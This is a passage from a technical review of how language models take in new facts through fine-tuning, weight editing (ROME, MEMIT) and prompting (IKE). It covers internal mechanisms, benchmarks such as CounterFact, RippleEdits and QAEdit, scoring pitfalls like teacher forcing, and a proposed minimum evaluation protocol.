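| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.3 | 12.6 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.6 | 18.2 | 45.8 |

On the academic facts, the share of two-step questions the models answered rose from 5–8 per cent to 18–31 per cent. The models did much better when asked to name the protein that carries both of two drugs. They were right 77 to 98 per cent of the time, probably because that protein was already the answer to the question about each drug alone.

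Some of the failure isn't specific to fine-tuning, because models also have trouble combining two facts from pretraining, though apparently less trouble than this.

Dai and colleagues moved the vectors with a method they call self-patching. They run the model on a two-step question and save the vectors that layer i outputs at the first entity's name. They then run the same question again and replace layer j's outputs at that name with the saved vectors. These vectors come from the same question, so if the answer becomes correct, the model must already have held information that it wasn't using. Ordinary patching copies vectors from a run that gave the correct answer, but self-patching also works on questions that the model never answers correctly on its own.

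The researchers tried every pair of layers and mapped the results repeatedly during training. Before the model had memorised the facts, no move helped. Around the time it memorised them, some moves started to produce the right answer, even though the untouched model still failed. Among runs that eventually succeeded, at least one move fully restored the answer at that point in 73 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B runs and 63 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B runs, while the untouched models succeeded in only 12 and 5 per cent. With further training, more moves helped, until either the model no longer needed one or the set of helpful moves stopped growing too soon.

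Dai and colleagues attribute the second outcome to the training loss. Once a model answers every training question correctly, the loss is close to zero and further training barely changes the weights, even if the model can't use the facts elsewhere.

The helpful moves mostly took vectors from early or late layers and put them into middle ones. Moving late vectors would help if the model finishes retrieving the first fact too late to start on the second. In the tower example, "Rome" might become available at "Tower" only after the layers that could have looked up Rome's river. This doesn't explain why early vectors help, since they have had less processing than the ones they replace. Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores facts in layers that don't match the middle layers where two-step reasoning happens.

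The 18 to 54 per cent in the patched tests is an upper bound, because a question counted as recovered if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and that pair could differ between questions. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, so there were 1,296 possible pairs for each question. As a control, the researchers inserted vectors from an unrelated question, which raised that model's accuracy only from 11 to 18 per cent. But the control kept each vector in its own layer, which allowed only 36 attempts per question, and it would probably have scored higher with 1,296.

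Two other checks are more reassuring. Patching at the entity's name in Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.14 at a random position. In Qwen2.5-3B, vectors taken from the single-fact question worked in much the same pairs of layers as vectors from the two-step question, with a correlation of 0.80. Arbitrarily disturbing the network would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern.

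### Training the layers to line up

Nobody can try a thousand moves for every question in practice, so Dai and colleagues added the alignment to the training loss. For each token of the entity's name, their method penalises the distance between the vector h_mid, halfway up the network, and h_late, three quarters of the way up:

loss = −log p(answer | question) + λ · ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖².

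The optimiser treats h_late as fixed, so only the middle vector moves towards it. Training still uses only single-fact questions, and the finished model runs without patching. With λ = 1, accuracy on two-step questions rose from 8.5 to 16.6 per cent in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 9.6 to 18.7 per cent in Qwen2.5-3B. The two small Llama models gained about two percentage points each. Memorisation hardly changed.

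This method nearly doubled the Qwen scores but left at least four fifths of the questions unanswered. The relative distance it was meant to reduce fell from between 0.34 and 0.71 to about 0.001 on the two-step questions, so a mismatch between these two layers can be only part of the problem. In pilot runs on Qwen2.5-3B, pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 helped about as much as pulling layer 11 towards layer 18, so the gain may not come from moving late information earlier.

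Asking the model to reason in steps is simpler and sometimes more effective. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 12 to 39 per cent, but Qwen2.5-1.5B's only from 8 to 13. Once a model has written "Rome", the second step is an ordinary question about Rome.

Whether a model can build on a fact may also depend on how it represented the fact before fine-tuning. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) describes a test that teaches a model an arbitrary association, such as Paris with "crab", and checks whether the model extends it to Munich. It distinguishes active facts, which support such extensions, from inert ones, which the model can only recall. How well a linear function could read a fact from the model before fine-tuning was a better predictor of extension than recall was. This is a correlation, but it is another reason not to treat recall as proof that the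 model can use a fact.

### Learning how to answer a form of question

A model can also fail to recall a fact simply because the question ends in unfamiliar words. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on invented biographies until the models predicted the first token of each fact correctly more than 99 per cent of the time, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people. Accuracy on questions about the other half was near zero, and it improved only when the biographies had been worded in more varied ways.

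Such experiments make it hard to tell whether the model has learned the fact weakly or hasn't learned to answer that kind of question. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated these possibilities by training in two stages, mostly with Pythia-410M and invented countries. In the first stage, they trained one copy of the model on 1,000 capitals as plain statements, and another on the same capitals in five forms, including questions, dialogues and "Capital of A: B". In the second, they gave both copies identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all as statements.

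The table shows how often each copy then produced the right new capital, in per cent.

| Prompt | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5 | 80.1 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |

The first copy failed almost completely when a colon replaced "is". Training it four times as long on the new capitals didn't help with the list form, "- Capital of X:". The second stage was identical for both copies, so the second copy must have learned how to respond to such prompts before it was trained on the new capitals. The content of the first stage mattered much less than its form. Currencies worked almost as well as capitals, and even a first stage that gave every country the wrong capital raised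 average accuracy on the two colon forms to 68 per cent.

Xu and Chen (2025) reach a compatible conclusion mathematically in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*. In their simplified network, fine-tuning on questions can make the question format activate relation features stored earlier. The fine-tuning data doesn't have to include every fact, but it must cover enough of the ways the pretraining data expressed the relation.

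Jang and colleagues traced the difference to the vector at the last token, just before the answer. Inserting the vector from "The capital of X is" into the list prompt raised accuracy from 0 to 96.3 per cent. The opposite swap lowered accuracy on the statement from 99.7 to 2.3 per cent. Vectors from prompts about another country or about a currency worked nearly as well in the list prompt (95.1 and 94.6 per cent), so most of what the swap supplied did not depend on the fact.

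Much of it lay along a single direction. The researchers subtracted the vector for "The value of X:" from the vector for "The value of X is". Neither phrase mentions capitals, but adding the difference to the list prompt raised accuracy to 92.1 per cent.

They also shifted the vector at the last position during training. As the model learned new capitals from ordinary statements, they moved this vector towards the one that a different kind of prompt produces. They then removed the shift and tested the model on "The capital of X:", a form they hadn't used to calculate the shift. Accuracy was 94 per cent, compared with 2 per cent after training without a shift and 10 per cent with a random one. So the vector at the last position while a model learns a fact helps determine which prompts will later produce that fact.

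This may explain why fine-tuning on one sentence generalises poorly. When fine-tuning has attached a fact to the last token, the model may recall it only if the vector there resembles the one from training, just as ROME's update depends on a familiar key at "Tower". If so, the varied documents in SDF help partly by attaching the fact to many such vectors. Jang and colleagues didn't test natural documents, and larger models may already have learned the connections between forms. Without any intervention, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60 per cent of the list prompts that Pythia-410M always failed.

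The failures in the last two experiments occur at opposite ends of the path from the entity's name to the last token. For two-step questions, replacing the vector at the name worked best. For unfamiliar forms, replacing it there did nothing, but replacing the vector at the last token restored the answer. Both problems may affect the two-step questions, because these also had forms that the models hadn't seen in training. Replacing the vector at the end of those prompts scored 0.40 on average, lower than at the name but well above chance.

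### The same late pattern after four methods

The experiments above each examined fine-tuning alone, so they don't show how it differs from prompting or direct weight editing. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) compared ROME, MEMIT, IKE and fine-tuning of a single MLP layer, using each to change facts from CounterFact in the same two models, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B.

For every layer, they measured how much the attention output and the MLP output each changed the probability of an answer y at the last token. If h is the residual stream before the component adds its output c, the score is

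C(y) = log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h).

Both probabilities come from the logit lens. Cao and colleagues subtracted each component's score in the original model from its score in the edited one, then averaged the differences over roughly 50 successful and 50 failed edits per method. For IKE, which doesn't change the weights, they compared the model with and without the added examples.

All four methods produced a similar pattern when they succeeded. Attention in the middle and late layers accounted for most of the rise in the new answer. Attention and MLP layers together lowered the old answer, mainly in the middle of the network. The MLP layers contributed almost nothing to the new answer in GPT-2 XL and a modest amount in LLaMA2-7B.

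The first half of this pattern largely follows from how transformers work, because only attention moves information between positions. ROME and MEMIT change what the model adds at "Tower", and a prompt puts the word "Rome" earlier in the text. In each case attention has to carry the information to the last token, so its contribution should rise with all three methods. Fine-tuning is more informative, because a trained MLP layer also acts at the last token and could add "Rome" there directly. In LLaMA2-7B the trained layer was the twenty-second of 32, late enough for this to be a real possibility, but attention still dominated.

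The fall in the old answer may not mean that the network suppresses it, because the score uses probabilities, which must add up to one. The invented edit, for example, raises the logit of "Rome" from 4 to 9 and leaves "Paris" at 8. Ignoring all other words, the probability of "Paris" falls from 98 to 27 per cent and its log probability from −0.02 to −1.31. The score would then show suppression of "Paris" although nothing had lowered its logit. This effect can't fully explain the result in GPT-2 XL, where the MLP layers lowered the old answer without raising the new one much. But logits would be better evidence than log probabilities that the network actively suppresses the old fact.

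The shared pattern is also a poor indicator of an edit's quality. In GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning and ROME left the same kind of trace on the prompts where they succeeded. Fine-tuning changed the answer to 97 per cent of the edited prompts and ROME to 100 per cent, but fine-tuning changed the answer to only 9 per cent of paraphrases, compared with 80 per cent for ROME.

Because the scores are only observations, Cao and colleagues followed up with an intervention, a steering method that shifts the model's internal vectors towards those associated with the new answer without changing the weights. Applying it to the combined attention and residual signal in layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL changed the answers to 99 per cent of the edited prompts and 93 per cent of paraphrases. Applying it in layers 0 to 25 changed the answers to 22 per cent of the edited prompts, and applying it only to MLP outputs in layers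 15 to 40 changed 3 per cent.

This confirms that the middle and late layers are a good place to control the answer. It is weaker evidence that the four original methods work specifically through attention, because steering only the residual stream in the same layers worked nearly as well, at 98 per cent.

### Different causes upstream

Editing and fine-tuning do differ in how they change single components. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traced circuits in GPT-2 and TinyLlama before and after an edit. In one example, ROME changed a fact so that the answer became "Intel". Before the edit, an attention head in layer 15 copied "controller" from the prompt. Afterwards, the same head extracted "Intel" from the position of the subject, where ROME had put it. When layer 0 was fine-tuned instead of edited with ROME, training wrote the new answer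 directly into the trained component.

These findings are compatible with the shared pattern. Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned layer 0 in their GPT-2 XL tests, so the two comparisons involve much the same kind of training. One measures what each layer contributes to the answer at the last token, and the other examines how the new information entered the network. The same late attention layers can receive "Rome" from several sources. With a prompt, heads that favour the context can copy it from the text. After a ROME edit, over-attention can carry an exaggerated signal from "Tower". After fine-tuning, a layer can supply it wherever training changed that layer's output.

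*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that edits change activations mainly from the edited layer onward, while later fine-tuning changes a broader range of layers in models such as GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2. Part of this difference was certain in advance, because if an edit changes only layer 17, layers 0 to 16 must behave as before on the same prompt. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) hypothesises that edited facts are concentrated in the changed layer, whereas facts from pretraining are spread over several, but it groups fine-tuning of selected layers with ROME.

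That grouping seems right, because "fine-tuning" covers two different interventions. Training one MLP layer restricts the new fact to that layer, much as ROME does. Training the whole network can change the enrichment at "Tower", the attention that reads it and the MLP layers at the last token. The recall pathway that Nief and colleagues found uses O matrices and late MLP layers, and neither comparison of fine-tuning with ROME trained both together. So the four-method study can't show that full fine-tuning works the same way as an edit.

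Multi-step questions may expose another difference. In the circuits Yao and colleagues examined, a head that had extracted the answer to the second step extracted the newly inserted fact, "China", after the edit. For the tower, this would mean answering "Rome" when asked which river flows through its city. Yao and colleagues' case is a single example, which is too little to say that edits typically fail this way. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the new fact seemed not to reach the fine-tuned models' reasoning at all.

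Some newer editing methods target this weakness. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes one, MCircKE, which edits the circuit that a model uses for multi-step questions. After edits to the first step, the logit lens showed the new intermediate answer rising from a median rank of 1,072 to 34 in the last layer. This suggests that the new fact enters the computation, but it doesn't prove that the later steps use the intermediate answer.

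Dynamic weight grafting could settle some of these questions, because it works on any two versions of a model with the same architecture. If ROME acts as its formula implies, the edited weights should produce "Rome" when they run only at "Tower" and do almost nothing when they run only at "in". Fully fine-tuned weights in Gemma or Llama should have a substantial effect at "in". Nief and colleagues grafted only fine-tuned weights, so they did not test the prediction about ROME. Studying prompting requires another tool, such as cutting attention links, because prompting creates no second set of weights.

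### Internal effects by route

The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. Its ratings concern the pathway, not whether the route changes the answer. Most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, several of them released before 2024, so even the better-supported entries may not describe current large models.

| Route | Component changed | Pathway used | Strength of evidence |
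|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, including IKE | No weights, only the input | Attention carries "Rome" from the prompt to the last token, in competition with recall of "Paris" | Fairly strong. Removing or rescaling heads changes the answer in models of up to 13 billion parameters, but a head's role can vary with the prompt |
| ROME | W_out in one MLP layer | A new value at "Tower", which later attention carries to the last token | Strong for the first step, which the method itself sets. Moderate for the second, mainly from GPT-2 XL |
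| MEMIT | W_out in several MLP layers | Much the same as ROME, with the new value built up over several layers | Moderate. Attribution, masks and trained prefixes agree, but few experiments isolate the later steps |
| Fine-tuning one MLP layer | That layer | The trained layer supplies the answer, and middle and late attention promotes it | Weak. It rests on attribution scores and a few traced circuits in small, older models |
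| Fine-tuning all weights | Potentially every matrix | Enrichment at the subject, and recall at the last token through O matrices and late MLP layers | Fairly strong for templated facts in four models of 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters. One small test used natural text |
| SDF | A low-rank addition to the weights | Unknown, perhaps both enrichment and recall | Very weak. Probes can detect the new belief but don't show which pathway produces the answer |

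## Scoring whether the change worked

To find out how often a change works, researchers have to ask the changed model many questions and count the right answers, because internal traces can't show this. The total depends a good deal on what counts as right.

Most papers report efficacy (success on the edited prompt), generalization (success on paraphrases) and specificity (preservation of unrelated answers). Some call efficacy "reliability" and specificity "locality", and use "portability" for success on the consequences of an edit.

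Suppose edit i should change the object from o_i to o_i*. Let X_i be the test prompts for that edit and P′ the edited model's probabilities. One way to compute efficacy or generalization is

preference score = share of x in X_i with P′(o_i* | x) > P′(o_i | x), averaged over all edits.

For efficacy, X_i contains only the edited prompt, and for generalization it contains the paraphrases. For specificity, X_i contains prompts about other subjects for which o_i is still the right answer, so the inequality is reversed.

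The alternative is to let the model write an answer, G′(x), and check it:

generation score = share of x in X_i with G′(x) = o_i*, averaged over all edits.

Suppose an edited model gives "Rome" a probability of 4 per cent, "Paris" 3 per cent and "France" 40 per cent. The edit succeeds by the preference score because "Rome" is more likely than "Paris", although the model would output "France". The two scores can differ widely. In the comparison of single edits described earlier, plain fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL succeeded on 88 per cent of paraphrases by preference. Cao and colleagues counted how often the model produced the new object and got 9 per cent. They also trained a different layer, so the scoring may explain only part of the difference.

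### CounterFact and zsRE

The two standard datasets differ mainly in their unrelated questions. Only the London question in the table is a real item. The others show what an entry for the tower would look like.

| | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | The Eiffel Tower is located in … (Rome) | Which city is the Eiffel Tower in? (Rome) |
| Paraphrase | To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to … (Rome) | Where would I find the Eiffel Tower? (Rome) |
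| Unrelated question | The Louvre is located in … (Paris) | When was the clock tower built in London? (1859) |

CounterFact has 21,919 records, each with two paraphrases and about ten prompts on neighbouring subjects, which share the edited subject's old object. A zsRE record has one paraphrase and one unrelated question from elsewhere in the dataset. CounterFact's neighbours are the harder test, because an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location is much more likely to affect the Louvre, which is also in Paris, than a London clock. The plain fine-tuning that nearly halved GPT-2 XL's accuracy on these neighbours lowered its accuracy on zsRE's unrelated questions only from 24.2 to 23.2 per cent.

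The same thing happens with prompting. Cao and colleagues reported a specificity of 0.34 for IKE on CounterFact in LLaMA2-7B. For the same model on zsRE, *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 0.64 and cites 0.69 from an earlier run by the developers of EasyEdit, a model-editing library.

Any specificity score also needs to be compared with the unedited model's score. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) divides a version of CounterFact into two nearly equal parts and tests Llama 3 8B Instruct on both before any edit. The model scored 36 per cent on one part and zero on the other by one measure of accuracy, and 98 and 81 per cent by a second measure.

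Ten neighbours are also a small sample of everything an edit might disturb. In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the embeddings of CounterFact prompts to make 6,000 inputs that are close to the edited facts but don't correspond to any particular sentence. They then compared the model's final internal vector before and after editing, on a scale where 100 means no change in direction. GPT-2 XL edited with AlphaEdit scored 70 on CounterFact's neighbours, not far below the unedited model's 79, but only 68 on this measure. A vector can move without changing any answer, so a low score signals possible errors but doesn't show how many there are.

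### What an average hides

Cao and colleagues' results from 120 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL show why a single summary number can mislead. The means below cover only these three scores.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| IKE | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

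The harmonic mean of efficacy E, generalization G and specificity S is

H = 3 / (1/E + 1/G + 1/S).

For fine-tuning, the harmonic mean is 3 / (1.03 + 11.11 + 1.25) = 0.22. CounterFact's usual overall score is a harmonic mean because one bad score lowers it sharply. An arithmetic mean would be too high, since even an unedited model might score 0, 0 and 1, which averages to 0.33.

Fine-tuning and IKE score equally well by the arithmetic mean, but they fail in opposite ways. The fine-tuned model would complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Rome" but answer most rewordings with something else. With IKE, the model would answer most rewordings with "Rome" but often get the Louvre's location wrong. Someone correcting one encyclopedia entry and someone testing a tour-guide chatbot would want different methods.

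Even the harmonic mean doesn't show whether the same edits pass all three tests. If each edit either passes or fails each test, ROME's scores are compatible with anything from 66 to 80 per cent of edits passing all three, and IKE's with anything from 0 to 17 per cent. It would be more useful to report the share of edits that pass all three.

IKE's specificity is low partly because the new fact is placed before every test question, so the model can copy "Rome" even when the question is about the Louvre. Retrieving the fact only for relevant questions would remove much of this effect, but the score would then have to include retrieval errors.

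Zheng and colleagues report 77 per cent for IKE on GPT-J, much higher than Cao and colleagues' 0.17, but they used a larger model and 32 examples rather than 16, and they scored preference. The choice of examples also matters. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a retrieval policy that discarded every retain example because its training penalised whatever didn't increase edit success.

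### When the test supplies part of the answer

Many published scores come from a procedure called teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the question together with the correct answer. At each position, the test checks whether the model's top prediction is the next correct token. For an answer y* of T tokens to question q, the score is

match = (1/T) · number of positions t where the top token given q, y*_1 … y*_{t−1} is y*_t.

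Suppose the edit says that the photographer Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola, and that "Horacio" and "Coppola" are one token each. Generating freely, the model might answer "Pablo Neruda". Under teacher forcing, it gets the first token wrong, but the test then supplies the correct token, "Horacio", and the model may well predict "Coppola" next. It then scores 0.5 for getting one of the two tokens right, even though it would not have produced "Horacio Coppola" on its own. In free generation, also called autoregressive decoding, the model continues from its own earlier tokens, so a wrong first token usually makes the whole answer wrong.

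Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such choices inflate results. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and tried to correct the unedited model's wrong answers by editing it. Six methods, each making one edit at a time, fixed an average of 38.5 per cent of the errors in Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with an average of about 96 per cent under the usual scoring.

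Across three models, realistic scoring also lowered average efficacy from 96.5 to 55.7 per cent on CounterFact and from 95.6 to 43.8 per cent on zsRE, so harder questions aren't the main reason for the drop.

To find the causes, Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8b on 3,000 QAEdit questions, changing one part of the test at a time. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the figures are percentages. FT-M fine-tunes the model, and GRACE and WISE add a separate memory to it.

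| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Task instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Free generation | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Judge model decides if the answer is right | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

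For every method except GRACE, scores fell more when the test stopped cutting each output to the length of the correct answer than when it dropped teacher forcing, the problem the paper's abstract singles out. Left to stop by themselves, edited models wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, or gave the right date and then contradicted it. In tests without the task instruction, the drop was even larger, and FT-M's score fell from 100 to 20 per cent.

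Repetition is a fault in an answer, but the edit may not always be the cause. Some models ramble even without being edited. Running the same test on facts the unedited model already knew would show how much of the loss comes from the model itself. Yang and colleagues also didn't test any prompting method, so their figures can't show whether prompting would have lost as much.

Scoring freely generated text is becoming more common. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses it as a core measure and attributes part of the gap between the two kinds of score to large weight updates.

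### Testing the consequences

A model can pass all of these tests and still say that the tower is in France. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to catch such failures. It has six kinds of test, five of which apply to the tower:

| Test | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
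| Logical generalization | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy |
| Compositionality I (continue from the new object) | Which river flows through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands? | The Tiber |
| Compositionality II (arrive from another subject) | In which city is the best-known tower by Gustave Eiffel's company? | Rome |
| Subject aliasing | Where is La dame de fer? | Rome |
| Relation specificity | What is the Eiffel Tower made of? | Iron |

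The remaining test, preservation, applies to relations that can have several objects. After an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should still name Tyka Nelson as his sister.

The main part of the benchmark has 4,000 edits. Half insert facts that were recent in 2022, a quarter replace randomly chosen facts with false ones, and a quarter do the same for popular subjects. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions on average, which a program generated from Wikidata using handwritten rules and templates for 54 relations.

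Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked, and only questions that relied on facts the model could already state correctly, so that facts missing from the model beforehand didn't count as failures of the edit. The model generated up to 20 tokens, and the answer counted as correct if it contained any accepted name for the target.

ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38 and 66 per cent. A prompt that began "Imagine that" and stated the new fact had the best results overall. Its average was more than 10 points above ROME's in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and 29 points above in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. But on recent facts in GPT-NeoX, ROME scored 54 per cent on the Compositionality I questions and the prompt scored 29 per cent.

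After ROME edits to GPT-J, the model answered 53.8 per cent of the logical generalization questions correctly for random subjects but only 5.5 per cent for popular ones, perhaps because a popular subject is connected to so many other facts. The Eiffel Tower would count as a popular subject.

Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 missed consequences for each combination of method and model. The model gave the old answer in 10 to 32 per cent of them. In the rest, it wrote something like "unknown" or gave some other wrong or irrelevant answer. Checking only whether "France" has disappeared would therefore miss most failures.

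### Why two studies disagree about prompting

On the popular part of RippleEdits, Cao and colleagues found almost the opposite of what Cohen and colleagues had found. With Cohen and colleagues' prompt, GPT-NeoX answered 92 per cent of the Compositionality I questions correctly, compared with 29 per cent after ROME. In Cao and colleagues' test, LLaMA2-7B with IKE answered 6 per cent of the Compositionality I questions and none of the Compositionality II questions correctly, compared with 20 and 4 per cent after ROME.

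Cohen and colleagues' filters can't explain all of this. About 86 per cent of the questions about popular subjects passed the filters for GPT-NeoX. Even if the model had failed every question the filters removed, its score would have fallen only from 92 per cent to about 79.

Weight edits also did worse in the later study, so the scoring must differ too. The table shows MEMIT's results for popular subjects in GPT-2 XL, as percentages.

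| Test | Cohen and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compositionality I | 45 | 24 |
| Compositionality II | 21 | 0 |
| Subject aliasing | 100 | 22 |
| Relation specificity | 24 | 38 |

In the later study, only 55 per cent of these MEMIT edits worked on the edited prompt. If Cao and colleagues counted the failed edits, that alone could lower a score of 45 to about 25, but it would lower a score of 100 only to 55, well above 22. The length of the answer is one possible cause of the rest of the drop. Cohen and colleagues accepted a correct name anywhere in 20 tokens, so "a city in Italy, namely Rome" would pass. A test that compared only the first few tokens would reject it.

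None of this explains why prompting went from best to worst. The most likely cause is that the two studies used different prompts. "Imagine that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" prompts the model to reason from a supposition. IKE's examples show it how to complete sentences about a named subject and when to leave an answer unchanged. A model that learns from them may treat anything worded differently as unrelated to the edit. IKE's other scores in LLaMA2-7B fit this explanation. It scored 5 per cent on aliases, where the subject has a different name, and 86 per cent on relation specificity, where the answer should stay unchanged.

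IKE doesn't always do badly on consequences. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* reports a portability score of 0.71 for IKE on zsRE in Llama-2-7B, although teacher forcing may have raised that score. Running both prompts on the same questions with the same scoring would show which handles consequences better. For now, Cohen and colleagues' result is good evidence for using a plain supposition in the prompt, and Cao and colleagues' result is a reason to test IKE before relying on it for anything beyond the stated fact.

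### Longer chains and questions with several answers

MQuAKE, a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues (2023), tests edits with questions that require chaining two, three or four facts, such as who the president of the United States is married to after an edit has changed the president. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), performance generally falls as the number of steps rises, and models also did worst on the two-step questions in RippleEdits.

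Each step in such a chain usually has one answer. *COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) has 11,924 questions in which a step can have several answers and the model must combine or filter lists. One question is where both *Christine* and *Pacific Heights* were filmed. Before the edit, the answer is Los Angeles. The edit adds San Francisco and New York to the locations for *Christine*, so the right answer becomes San Francisco and Los Angeles.

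Their accuracy is the average of two percentages: how many of the newly correct items the model lists, and how many of the items that were correct all along. The table gives this average for single edits. MeLLo and PokeMQA store the new facts outside the model, break the question into steps and look up each step, so they also work on models whose weights are closed.

| Model | ROME | MEMIT | MeLLo | PokeMQA |
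|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.3 | 22.4 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.0 | 28.6 | 15.6 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 | 19.1 | 16.0 | 13.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | – | – | 47.1 | 24.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | – | 23.6 | 39.5 |

(The abstract credits the 39.5 per cent on GPT-4o-mini to MeLLo, but the results table gives it to PokeMQA.)

MEMIT's lead on the smallest model is partly due to how the answers are scored. Cheng and colleagues read the answers and found that the edited model tended to give the inserted items in response to any related question, whether or not they belonged there. The accuracy measure gives credit for listing the new items but has no penalty for listing them where they are wrong, so an edit that makes the model overuse them can look like one that supports reasoning. Adding questions to which the new object is a plausible but wrong answer would reveal this.

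MeLLo had a different weakness, in breaking questions down. With its original examples, which never showed how to find the overlap between two lists, it sometimes left that step out of its plan. It would have made this mistake whatever the stored fact was.

### Expressed doubt

Cao and colleagues also checked whether the model kept the new answer after an objection. One prompt repeats the new answer with question marks, says it contradicts the speaker's understanding, and asks for the correct one. The other restates the old fact, adds a reply that agrees and apologises, and then asks the question again. The table shows how often the model kept the new answer, in per cent.

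| Method | GPT-2 XL, protest | GPT-2 XL, old fact restated | LLaMA2-7B, protest | LLaMA2-7B, old fact restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 17 | 3 | 1 | 66 |
| ROME | 36 | 7 | 3 | 41 |
| MEMIT | 25 | 3 | 12 | 54 |
| IKE | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

These scores are poor, but they need a control. The protest states that the answer is something else, and a model whose output tends to follow its input might change its answer just as readily when the original fact is true. Putting the same protest after "The Louvre is located in Paris" would show how easily it overturns a belief that nobody has changed. The large differences between the two prompts in LLaMA2-7B also suggest that wording has a strong effect.

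Cao and colleagues' own steering method scored between 97 and 100 per cent. It acts whenever a detector recognises a relevant prompt, so it can keep making the model answer "Rome" however good the objection is. The method is therefore robust, but its score doesn't show that the model considered the objection and kept its belief. Longer debates and probes of the model's internal vectors test that better.

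HalluEditBench, from *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), scores edits on robustness as well as efficacy, generalization, portability and locality. Its main contribution is to test edits on facts the model had answered incorrectly before the edit. Many datasets don't check this, so a right answer afterwards is weak evidence that the edit worked. For the tower, where the edit goes from true to false, the equivalent check is to confirm that the unedited model answers "Paris".

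### A minimum protocol

Anyone checking whether a change worked should run at least the following tests on both the original and the changed model. If the change was made by prompting, the added text should stay in the prompt for every test or, if a lookup supplies that text, the lookup should run as it would in use.

1. Ask the edited question and let the model write freely until it stops. Read some of the answers, and record the new object, the old object and anything else as separate outcomes.

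2. Ask several paraphrases that differ in form as well as wording, including a question, a statement to complete and a request for advice.

3. Ask about the consequences in the specification, with at least one question that continues from the new object and one that reaches the subject under another name. Check that the original model knows the other facts involved.

4. Ask about nearby facts. Include subjects that share the old object, such as the Louvre, other properties of the tower, and questions to which "Rome" would be a tempting mistake.

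5. Test general ability with a standard benchmark and a sample of ordinary text.

6. Report every score separately, together with the number of trials and an uncertainty interval.

For a success rate p over n trials, a suitable 95 per cent interval is the Wilson interval,

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96.

If each edit counts as one trial, ROME's score of 0.80 on paraphrases over 120 edits is consistent with a true rate from 0.72 to 0.86. Its perfect efficacy score is consistent with a true rate as low as 0.97. Only 73 of Cao and colleagues' 120 popular edits had Compositionality II questions, so a score of zero on those questions is consistent with a true rate as high as 0.05.

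In evaluating a method, each edit counts as one trial, because the answers to ten paraphrased questions about a single edit, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, tend to be right or wrong together. Those questions can count as separate trials in evaluating that edit alone, but the confidence interval then applies only to similar questions.

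## Testing how deeply the new belief is held

A model can answer paraphrased questions about a new fact correctly, draw the right conclusions from it and still give it up as soon as someone questions it. Slocum and colleagues therefore test belief depth, which they define as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. They check whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it, keeps it under challenge, and represents it in its internal vectors the way it represents true statements.

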